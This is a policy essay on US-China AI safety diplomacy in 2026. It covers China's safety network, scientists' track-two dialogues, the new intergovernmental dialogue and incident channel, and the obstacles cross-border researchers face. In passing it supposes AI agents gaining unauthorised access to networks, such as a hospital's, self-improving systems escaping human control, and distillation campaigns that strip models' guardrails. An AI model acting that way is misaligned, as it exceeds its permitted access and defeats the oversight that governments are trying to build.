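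At the 2026 World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG, the guests included people from the British, American, Dutch, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao spoke about misuse, loss of control during long tasks and the erosion of people's ability to think. He also presented his Tsinghua team's progress on automating safety tests. Participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have.

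This was probably more useful to foreign testers than a plenary of speeches. But Yao presented Tsinghua's tests, and the other technical talks came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA provided the room and the guest list. In a statement afterwards, it promised to "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" but did not mention any testers of its own.

### Whether it has gained staff, money or a testing role

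There is no public sign that CnAISDA has resources or authority of its own. In October 2025, Singer and his co-authors wrote in AI Frontiers that it still lacked dedicated staff, its own budget and a Chinese-language website. Sheehan, writing after the Beijing summit of May 2026, found it unclear whether CnAISDA had any power beyond that of its members. Asia Society called it an "emerging technical network" that summer and concluded that Beijing still had no clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier risks. Chinese institutions often reveal little about their finances, so a small secretariat could exist without outsiders knowing. A national testing programme would be much harder to miss, because foreign institutes and Chinese developers would have to deal with it.

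Beijing can set up an international body quickly when it wants to. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. A year later, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had a headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN Secretary-General attended the signing. None of the founding countries named in the article, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, were in the original network of safety institutes.

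This complicates the idea that Beijing backed CnAISDA to gain a seat abroad. The new organisation gives China a much larger international role, with a focus on helping developing countries to use AI. The seat that CnAISDA was supposed to win has also lost some of its value. The founding director of the American institute resigned soon after Donald Trump took office. The United States had promised the international network $11 million, but $3.8 million of it was to come through an aid agency that the new administration largely dismantled. Chinese officials have still let CnAISDA continue, which may suggest that they wanted more than status, but this costs them little because conference sessions are cheap and the members already pay their own staff.

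### Influence through its members

Two of the leading figures listed on CnAISDA's website hold senior posts in a new working group on AI safety at TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became the group's chair in 2026. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260 answers to the country's main internet regulator, and its standards set out how companies must test their models, so the working group has a connection to binding rules that CnAISDA lacks.

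At the group's first meeting, in March, Zhou called for standards that anticipate frontier risks and for ways for countries to accept each other's test results. CnAISDA's guests discussed the second idea in July. They also heard a researcher from Zhou's laboratory describe a model for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety practices. TC260's priorities for the year include a similar assessment, so a foreign researcher at the July meeting may have seen an early version of a future Chinese standard and had a chance to comment on it.

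Zhou and Wei probably owe their posts more to their own institutions than to CnAISDA. The other three vice-chairs come from cybersecurity and police bodies, whose idea of a dangerous system may be quite different from theirs. Even so, the appointments show that people from the international safety discussion can get positions where they help write the rules.

Influence on the top leadership is harder to establish. Singer and colleagues saw the Politburo's April 2025 warning about "unprecedented" AI risks as a sign that CnAISDA's experts might be shaping leaders' views. But the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI that month was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which isn't a CnAISDA member. Three months later, Zheng warned in Shanghai that self-improving AI could escape human control. Worries about loss of control have therefore spread beyond the Tsinghua circle,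 and it is unclear how much credit belongs to Yao or Xue.

Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in July 2026, apparently for the first time. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies doubts that Chinese leaders are referring to the alignment failures that worry Western researchers. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests that they take safety more seriously now because Chinese models are close to the frontier. That change might have happened without any scientific dialogue. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers still largely see AI as powerful but governable.

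Yao and Xue have access to people in power. In July 2025, for example, Yao joined Hinton at a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. But Sheehan finds that the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, while those who have it often have little experience of foreigners or interest in meeting them. CnAISDA's professors mostly belong to the first group. They can explain a foreign proposal to officials and vouch for the people behind it, but they can't make DeepSeek hand over a model before release.

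This makes CnAISDA's members more promising partners for researchers outside China than CnAISDA itself. A researcher with a new test for deception in AI models, for example, would do better to approach the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which can run the test and whose director now chairs a standards group. CnAISDA's meetings are a convenient place to make contact.

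## Whether scientists' dialogues have changed what governments do

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss some of the topics scientists wanted them to discuss, including AI incidents and testing models before release. They may have taken these ideas from the scientists or come up with them independently, since anyone who had read about an escaped AI agent could have thought of a hotline between the two governments.

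### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, led to little, and people who follow the subject disagree about why. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the United States sent technical experts to explain the gravest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on AI chips. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives much the same account.

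Asia Society is more critical of the American delegation than McGuire is. It describes both delegations as generalists and says the talks sorely lacked technical expertise. A National Security Council director and a State Department envoy led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. In both accounts, China sent diplomats. Both descriptions of the American team could be true if its leaders were generalists who brought specialists with them. McGuire was probably better informed, but he had more reason to defend the American delegation.

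Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this agreement. The dialogue didn't continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Official talks on AI risk then stopped until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Washington issued no matching statement in the weeks that followed, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months.

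### The September agreement

On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with the United States, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they discussed AI along with economic matters. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The trade team led the Chinese side, whereas diplomats had led it in Geneva.

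Xi went to the White House four days later. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that they could continue to discuss AI's risks and benefits. Trump, however, said publicly at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reported.

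The White House published the results late the next evening. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), confirmed the dialogue and the channel but still called the technology artificial intelligence. Because the two governments describe their agreement differently, each American claim about the talks is worth checking against the Chinese version.

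Neither government explained which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital's network, the company would first have to tell Beijing, so China would need a rule requiring it to report such incidents. Chinese officials would then check whether the incident met a threshold both governments had agreed on, and if it did, technical staff would alert their American counterparts. The United States would need the same arrangements for its own companies.

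Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders. But an official who has just discovered a break-in may not know whether it was an accident or an attack, which is when a hotline is most useful.

The Chinese side left the details for November because time had been short, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It suggests three subjects for the November meeting: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and how to grade risks; which incidents the two countries should report, how fast, and what should happen to a country that doesn't; and bringing more countries into the discussion.

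### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their agreement on military AI to CNBC, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. In China's published account, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the account mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The Czech article also asks whether Bessent's rule would require an officer to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

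Trump's account was vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits on the technology. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but the Chinese government has so far not published the rule, and a Chinese general who wanted to ignore it could point that out.

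The AI dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. Three days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It remains uncertain whether the delegations met. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China had just extended that suspension by only two months, roughly to the end of the current trade truce on 10 January. A tariff dispute could easily delay the AI talks, because the same officials run both sets of negotiations. Trump and Xi may have another chance to discuss AI in December, when Xi is expected at the G20 summit in Miami.

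### How to test for influence

Much of what the governments have announced resembles earlier proposals by the scientists, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the scientists influenced them. A stronger case would also require identifying people who carried the ideas from the scientists to the officials, and ruling out other reasons for adopting them.

| Official step | Earlier proposal from scientists or other experts | Possible route to officials | Other explanation |
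|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | The Oxford dialogue called for coordinated global action seven months earlier | None apparent | Both governments had already signed the Bletchley declaration |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | None of the five Beijing red lines covers nuclear command | None apparent from IDAIS | Both countries fear an accidental nuclear war |
| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | The London dialogue had warned about non-state actors a month before | Tsinghua scholars who advise China's foreign ministry | Alarm over Claude Mythos, and a summit that needed results |
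| Incident channel, September 2026 | The Venice dialogue proposed incident reporting in 2024; Chinese scholars proposed a channel in May 2026 | The same scholars, although the trade teams held the talks | The Hugging Face break-in and the Cold War hotline |
| Plan to exchange testing methods, November 2026 | Singer, Xiao and others had suggested it | Track-two talks | Both countries already test models and need better methods |
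| Military understanding, November 2026 | None of the five red lines covers it | None apparent from IDAIS | An extension of the 2024 nuclear understanding |

Governments might have reached the May 2026 agreement without the scientists' dialogues, though it looks like the dialogues' best result. A month after the London statement, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from the kind of people the statement had warned about. But Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos before the London meeting, so the scientists and the officials were reacting to the same model. Bessent had also warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale, which was reason enough for a Treasury secretary to raise the subject with Beijing.

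Mythos explains the alarm better than the choice of China as a partner. The trade negotiations help explain that choice, since the two governments were already meeting and both wanted something to announce. The negotiations may also explain why the agreement has so little detail, because trade negotiators can quickly agree to hold another meeting but need engineers to set a threshold for reporting a runaway agent.

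The case that scientists influenced the incident channel is slightly stronger. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan suggested incident reporting and early warning. The governments agreed to create a channel that September. China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, according to Asia Society, and one of its main sources of advice is the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan leads and where Fu Ying is honorary dean. An idea from the dialogues could therefore have reached Chinese diplomats through that institute.

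He Lifeng, rather than diplomats, ran the September talks, so the institute's ties to the foreign ministry don't show that its advice reached him. On the American side, Asia Society finds that officials, including those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have not engaged seriously with China's safety community. Chinese scientists would therefore have had to reach Bessent through American colleagues. Some may have done so, but that would need evidence.

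The delegations in Shenzhen also don't show whether scientists influenced either government. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* names seven American and eight Chinese officials who accompanied the presidents, and none is an AI scientist. But scientists rarely attend summits and do their advising beforehand. The Chinese delegation included Zheng Shanjie, who heads the planning agency that reportedly oversees CnAISDA, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who ranks above the internet regulator in the party hierarchy. The regulator's assessments of AI threats probably reach the leadership quickly through Cai, so a scientist who persuaded the regulator might have more effect in Shenzhen than one who persuaded a diplomat.

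The scientists' influence is easier to detect in proposals that few other people were making. Nearly everyone who writes about US-China talks on AI recommends a hotline, so its adoption is little evidence of who persuaded the governments. The IDAIS proposals for safety cases, tripwires and conditions on market access were more unusual. If either government had proposed one of these in September, the scientists would be an obvious source, but the announcements contain none of them.

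The subjects suggested for November, especially the attempt to define serious loss of control, come closer to showing that the dialogues influenced governments. The commentator who listed them had recently spoken to core participants in US-China track-two talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. But he had also spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, and China's own standards committee had been grading AI risks since 2025, so the idea could have come from any of these sources.

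One essay is a clearer sign that scientific advice reaches policy experts. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, published it on the day Trump arrived in Beijing. The essay urged China and the United States to manage AI together. It cited the International AI Safety Report on how fast AI is advancing and gave Mythos as an example. The citation is better evidence of influence than a similar idea would be, because it shows where the writers got their information. But it only shows influence on a think tank, and the report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is separate from the dialogues.

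The dialogues may have saved governments time even if officials came up with all the important ideas themselves, a benefit this kind of test would miss. Official talks stopped for two years after Geneva, while the scientists met in Venice, Shanghai, London and Singapore. When the governments wanted to talk again, some people in both countries already knew what their counterparts meant by "loss of control".

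### Chinese policy at home

Chinese policy offers more possible examples of influence, and dates are again the best guide. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which seem similar to the proposals in the 2024 IDAIS statement from Venice.

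However, Chinese officials had used much of this language before the first dialogue. MIRI, an American institute that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, quotes a speech that China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, made in July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting. Zhang wanted to stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He asked for risk warning and response mechanisms, and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Xue's committee had called for human control of AI in 2021. If Xue influenced Xi's language, he may have done so as a government adviser, without help from foreign scientists.

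Xi may have had a new reason to stress old concerns, since Mythos had by then shown what AI could do to computer networks. The conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It calls on leading AI companies to build in guardrails and proposes a global crisis-management system. The London signatories had shared these concerns in April, but here too a common cause may explain the overlap. Only about four of the statement's fifteen points are mainly about safety. Most of the others promote AI, open-source software and fairer access for developing countries.

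The record of China's standards committee, TC260, is more promising. It issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later, working with a national cybersecurity centre under the guidance of the internet regulator. The second version covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The second version appeared less than two months after the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their own risk framework and scientists met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI.

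The timing is suggestive, but officials usually need more than two months to draft, circulate and approve such a document. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, became chair of the committee's AI safety group only in 2026, so he was much better placed to influence version 3.0, which followed that year. Comparing the second and third versions would help test his influence. If the third adopted early-warning thresholds much like his laboratory's, that would be good evidence that ideas from the safety community can reach Chinese standards through him. It would show less about IDAIS, because Zhou didn't sign its Shanghai statement.

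The internet regulator's warnings this autumn about loss of control are weaker evidence, because they came after Xi's speech and Chinese regulators have good reason to take up a subject that the leader has just raised. The regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, so controlling information will probably remain a large part of what his agency means by safety.

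The World AI Cooperation Organization was influenced least by the scientists. It has little in common with the body they proposed at Venice beyond being international. It gives equal weight to capacity in innovation, application and governance, and its principles include respect for sovereignty. A government could join without ever telling anyone about a dangerous model, whereas the Venice proposal would have required incident reports. Premier Li Qiang and Xi both promoted the organisation because it suits China's diplomacy.

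### McGuire's case for pressure

McGuire accepts that China and the United States share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and that they will eventually have to cooperate, but he doubts that Beijing will cooperate in good faith now. He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about what a non-state actor might do with a model, and that they see safety talks as a chance to get the chips and technology they need to catch up.

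McGuire bases his argument partly on Geneva and partly on China's record on arms control. Chinese military strategists have written that great powers use arms control to protect their advantages, and that concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union. McGuire expects them to see any limit on AI the same way. He also thinks Chinese leaders have had no experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which changed American and Soviet leaders. The crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

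McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could relax its chip controls and hope that a stronger China kept its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could close the gaps in its controls and widen its lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He prefers the third. He argues that Chinese leaders who feared American AI would want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because the United States could catch them cheating and retaliate. Meanwhile, he would allow a dialogue if it covered only safety and not export controls.

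McGuire's plan has a gap between putting pressure on China and reaching an agreement. If China became desperate to limit American AI, the United States would be so far ahead that it would have little reason to accept limits. McGuire himself writes that China would have little leverage. Zilan Qian's doubt about whether any lead will ever feel large enough applies here too. The missile crisis is also a less clear precedent than McGuire suggests, because public alarm about nuclear tests had been growing since 1954.

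His view of what the governments have achieved is better supported. After the September summit he told a panel that its limited results might be close to the most that the relationship allowed. Neither government published anything after Shenzhen that went much further. He added that dialogue could still build confidence and help each government understand the risks, so he disagrees with advocates of talks less than the phrase "maximum pressure" suggests. Singer, who convenes track-two talks himself, also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

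Bessent's policy already resembles McGuire's in part. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips, and three days later Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but Beijing didn't cancel the meeting. Pressure and talks can evidently coexist for at least a few days. Bessent's policy departs from McGuire's advice in one important way, by putting the AI dialogue inside trade negotiations, where Chinese officials can most naturally ask for chips.

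### Signals and fragmented authority

MIRI's July review offers evidence against the claim, made by some Americans, that China has never shown interest in international rules on AI. It collects statements since 2017 in which Chinese leaders ask for such rules. In January 2025, for example, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

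McGuire could accept every quotation in it. He writes that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue, but complains that it won't accept limits or keep to them. Most of the statements favour a global framework, often under the United Nations, and require no concessions from China. The main exception is Xi's agreement on nuclear weapons, which concerns a decision no leader was eager to let a machine make.

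Singer has better evidence of a change, because it concerns completed work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to those from his company's tests. Chinese institutions can therefore do some of the technical work that an agreement would require, but this doesn't show whether the government would act on the results.

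Asia Society explains the failure in Geneva differently. It accepts that mistrust is fundamental, but argues that neither government has an institution that can test a frontier model, judge what the result means for national security, and commit the country to a response. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the regulator, the planning agency or the army. China could therefore fail to keep its promises even if its diplomats made them sincerely.

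The United States has much the same problem, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask which body speaks for Washington. Bessent leads the talks, but his department has a small staff and little history in AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test models but can't stop a release. The National Security Agency has authority and expertise, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for a Chinese delegation. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024, because their staff know what a bomb-maker would need to learn.

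On this account, we can infer less about Chinese intentions from the Geneva talks than McGuire thinks. Beijing may have sent diplomats because it wanted chips, because it had nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to discuss extreme risks, or quite possibly for both reasons.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected recent calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and said that development comes first, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. McGuire would have predicted that, but Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Another adviser, Gong Ke, suggested compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. Xue, who moderated, said that AI had already begun to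 improve itself. Chinese experts like these would probably support a shared reporting system long before they supported a pause.

### What would decide between them

Seeing China give up an advantage would be more informative than further speeches from Beijing, which won't settle the argument because both explanations predict them. China might tell Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model before anyone else noticed it, or hold back a strong model from Alibaba or DeepSeek because it had failed a safety test. If Chinese officials did either while the chip controls stayed in place, McGuire would have to revise his view of their motives.

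The make-up of the next Chinese delegation would also help distinguish bad faith from confusion or weak institutions. Asia Society is watching for whether it includes Zeng Yi, who has the technical knowledge that diplomats lack. If China sent people like him with authority to agree on thresholds, and they spent the meeting asking for chips, bad faith would be a more likely explanation than confusion. If they settled on a definition of a reportable incident, but the agreement then failed because no ministry could make companies comply, the fault would lie with the institutions.

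Timing could also help distinguish the two explanations. McGuire expects Beijing to become more cooperative after the American lead grows. Asia Society expects progress once each country gives one body the power to evaluate frontier models. The explanations will be hard to tell apart if both changes happen together, or if an AI disaster frightens everybody first.

The best evidence of the scientists' own influence would come from officials. Strong evidence would include a draft of the September agreement with wording taken from the Venice statement, or a negotiator's account of who suggested the incident channel. Historians of Pugwash waited decades for such documents and still disagree about its influence. The scientists could shorten the wait by recording now which proposals they gave to which officials, and when, and sealing the records until publication could no longer embarrass anyone.

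## What a researcher can in practice do across the border

IDAIS invites only a few dozen senior scientists to each meeting, so most researchers will never attend one. They can still take a job with an organisation behind the dialogues, write papers with foreign colleagues, visit the other country or translate its research. But there are few such jobs, and in 2026 both governments made several of these activities harder.

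### Jobs that span both countries

The Safe AI Forum had nine staff, in Britain and the United States, when it advertised for an events associate to start in spring 2026. Applicants didn't need a research record, because the job was to arrange things like venues, translation and transport for IDAIS and the forum's other events, such as workshops and study tours. In June, 80,000 Hours' job board listed no openings at the forum.

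The MATS fellowships may be an easier way in. Yawen Duan, who moved to the forum from Concordia AI, leads a stream on incidents and on how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise each other's safety tests. The qualities MATS lists for his stream include native or bilingual Chinese and existing contacts among researchers in either country. For another stream, led by Fynn Heide and two colleagues, MATS asks for a good understanding of Chinese AI governance but doesn't mention the language.

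Concordia AI has recruited for both Beijing and Singapore. Its *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* advertisement, from about 2024, described a Singapore post that combined writing about Chinese AI policy with organising meetings. Candidates needed professional-level reading and listening skills in Mandarin, and Concordia preferred Singaporean citizens or permanent residents. Another advertisement, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, was for a post in Beijing.

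Singapore also has technical jobs. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* advertisement offers direct employment there and in the United States. Policy researchers who would rather stay in the West could look at posts like those in IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*.

| Work | Employer | Terms advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Organising events | Safe AI Forum | $68,750–$96,082 a year; remote, with four to eight trips abroad |
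| Research fellowship (2025) | Safe AI Forum | $80,000–$140,000 a year, for 6 or 12 months; remote from anywhere |
| Governance research | Concordia AI | At least half the year in Singapore |
| Biosecurity research | Concordia AI | Part-time; at least 70% of the year in Beijing |
| Technical safety research | FAR.AI | Employment in Singapore or the US, or through an intermediary elsewhere |
| International strategy research | IAPS | $61,000–$130,000 a year; remote |

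Several of these advertisements have closed, and most of the employers are small. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* estimated that only about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on coordination between China and the West in 2021. The number has probably grown since, but someone who leaves one of these organisations may still wait a long time for a suitable job at another.

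People can also hold an affiliation in the other country without changing jobs. Kwan Yee Ng, who manages Concordia AI's part in track-two dialogues, is also a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London meeting, according to the initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng*.

### Papers, visits and translation

A researcher can write a joint paper with any willing colleague in the other country, but such papers are uncommon. By Knight's count, 141 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had both American and Chinese collaborators, about 5% more than in 2024. The conference as a whole grew by about 18%, and if joint papers had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 158.

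Two years are too few to establish a trend, but there is little collaboration between the two countries. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of NeurIPS authors from 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Fewer than 3% of the papers were collaborations between the two countries, even though about three-quarters of the authors worked in one or the other.

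Bucknall and colleagues' figures for safety research end in 2022. Nobody seems to have published a count for later years, so it isn't known whether the dialogues have led to more joint papers.

Visits can teach people things that papers leave out. In Shanghai in July, Alvin Wang Graylin heard that tariffs had become less of a grievance and that Chinese companies now mainly wanted Washington to take them off its restriction lists. Several people also told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency, as Graylin and colleagues report. A visitor with fewer connections would probably hear less, but could start with the public events around the conference, such as Concordia AI's safety forum, which featured Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen.

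A researcher can translate documents without travelling. Jeffrey Ding has pointed out that Western news about AI quickly reaches Chinese readers, while much less Chinese news reaches Western readers. The China AI Bulletin, a newsletter, tries to correct this by summarising Chinese papers on alignment, robustness and evaluations in English. Software can now do much of the sentence-by-sentence translation, so a person contributes most by choosing which documents matter and explaining terms such as *anquan*. 80,000 Hours warns that full-time translation jobs in AI safety are hard to find.

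### When American rules reach research

Americans need a licence to supply certain goods and technology to organisations on the US Commerce Department's entity list. The restrictions generally do not cover published research, so an American can read a listed company's papers and discuss them with the people who wrote them. Sending that company unpublished code or advanced chips may require a licence.

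According to 80,000 Hours, Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all face US trade restrictions. Working for one of them could make it harder to get an American security clearance later, or to join sensitive projects with American partners. The restrictions on the academy are particularly awkward because its leaders have signed IDAIS statements and it does some of China's best-known safety work.

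Treasury sanctions are a separate system and can apply to writing a paper. In 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office said ordinary peer review and copy-editing were allowed. Co-authoring a paper with a sanctioned party, or substantially rewriting one for that party, could be a prohibited service, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026).

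In March 2026, confusion over which restrictions applied to the NeurIPS conference caused a boycott. On the 23rd, the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook that made compliance with US sanctions a condition of submission. The handbook linked to a government page covering more restrictions than the conference had to follow. As written, the policy shut out companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

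Two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for NeurIPS. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, accused the conference of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). On 27 March, CAST stopped taking applications to fund attendance at this year's conference. It also said it would no longer recognise papers accepted there (China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026)).

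The Transmitter reported that the organisers corrected the link and said they welcomed "all compliant institutions and individuals", as they had in earlier years. But Chinese scientific groups continued to object. Weeks later, according to CoinGeek, sixteen societies affiliated with CAST started their own AI governance initiative and criticised "academic barriers". The conference takes place in Sydney this December, and its author lists should show how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

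For many young Chinese researchers, CAST's response may matter more than the American rule. Most of them don't work for a sanctioned company, but many may need travel money or official recognition for their papers.

### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through large-scale distillation. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the companies had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026)).

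In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI made similar accusations. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such campaigns could also strip out a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. China's commerce ministry called US agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound".

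The countermeasures may harm safety researchers. The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual accounts and very heavy use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A team in Shanghai that sends an American model thousands of test questions through a reseller could look like a company copying it. If the developer then altered the answers, the team might unknowingly publish false results.

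The scale should help developers tell the difference. Testing every model in the joint study by Huang and colleagues on every simulated case would have taken 5,200 runs, not millions. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also reported that its new safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Still, a research team would do well to tell the developer about its tests in advance, or to use open-weight models.

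The accusation also makes some partnerships harder. Several of the six companies release the open-weight models that most need outside testing. An American university might now hesitate to approve a project with DeepSeek's staff even where no law forbids it.

### Chinese limits on people and technology

Until this year, Beijing's travel restrictions mainly affected people such as nuclear scientists, university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to go abroad. Officials choose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, whatever their job title or employer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. There was no public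 guidance on who was covered.

In September the restrictions reportedly spread to the spouses and children of key figures such as founders and company heads, even for short trips (Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel*). Officials can still approve a trip, but the organiser of a workshop in London can't be sure that an engineer from DeepSeek will arrive. The engineers whose decisions matter most are also the most likely to need permission, so meeting them in China or online is more dependable.

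Rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July also restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls would cover the weights and source code of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use and safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3 meets the size threshold. Open-source technology and research already in the public domain would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

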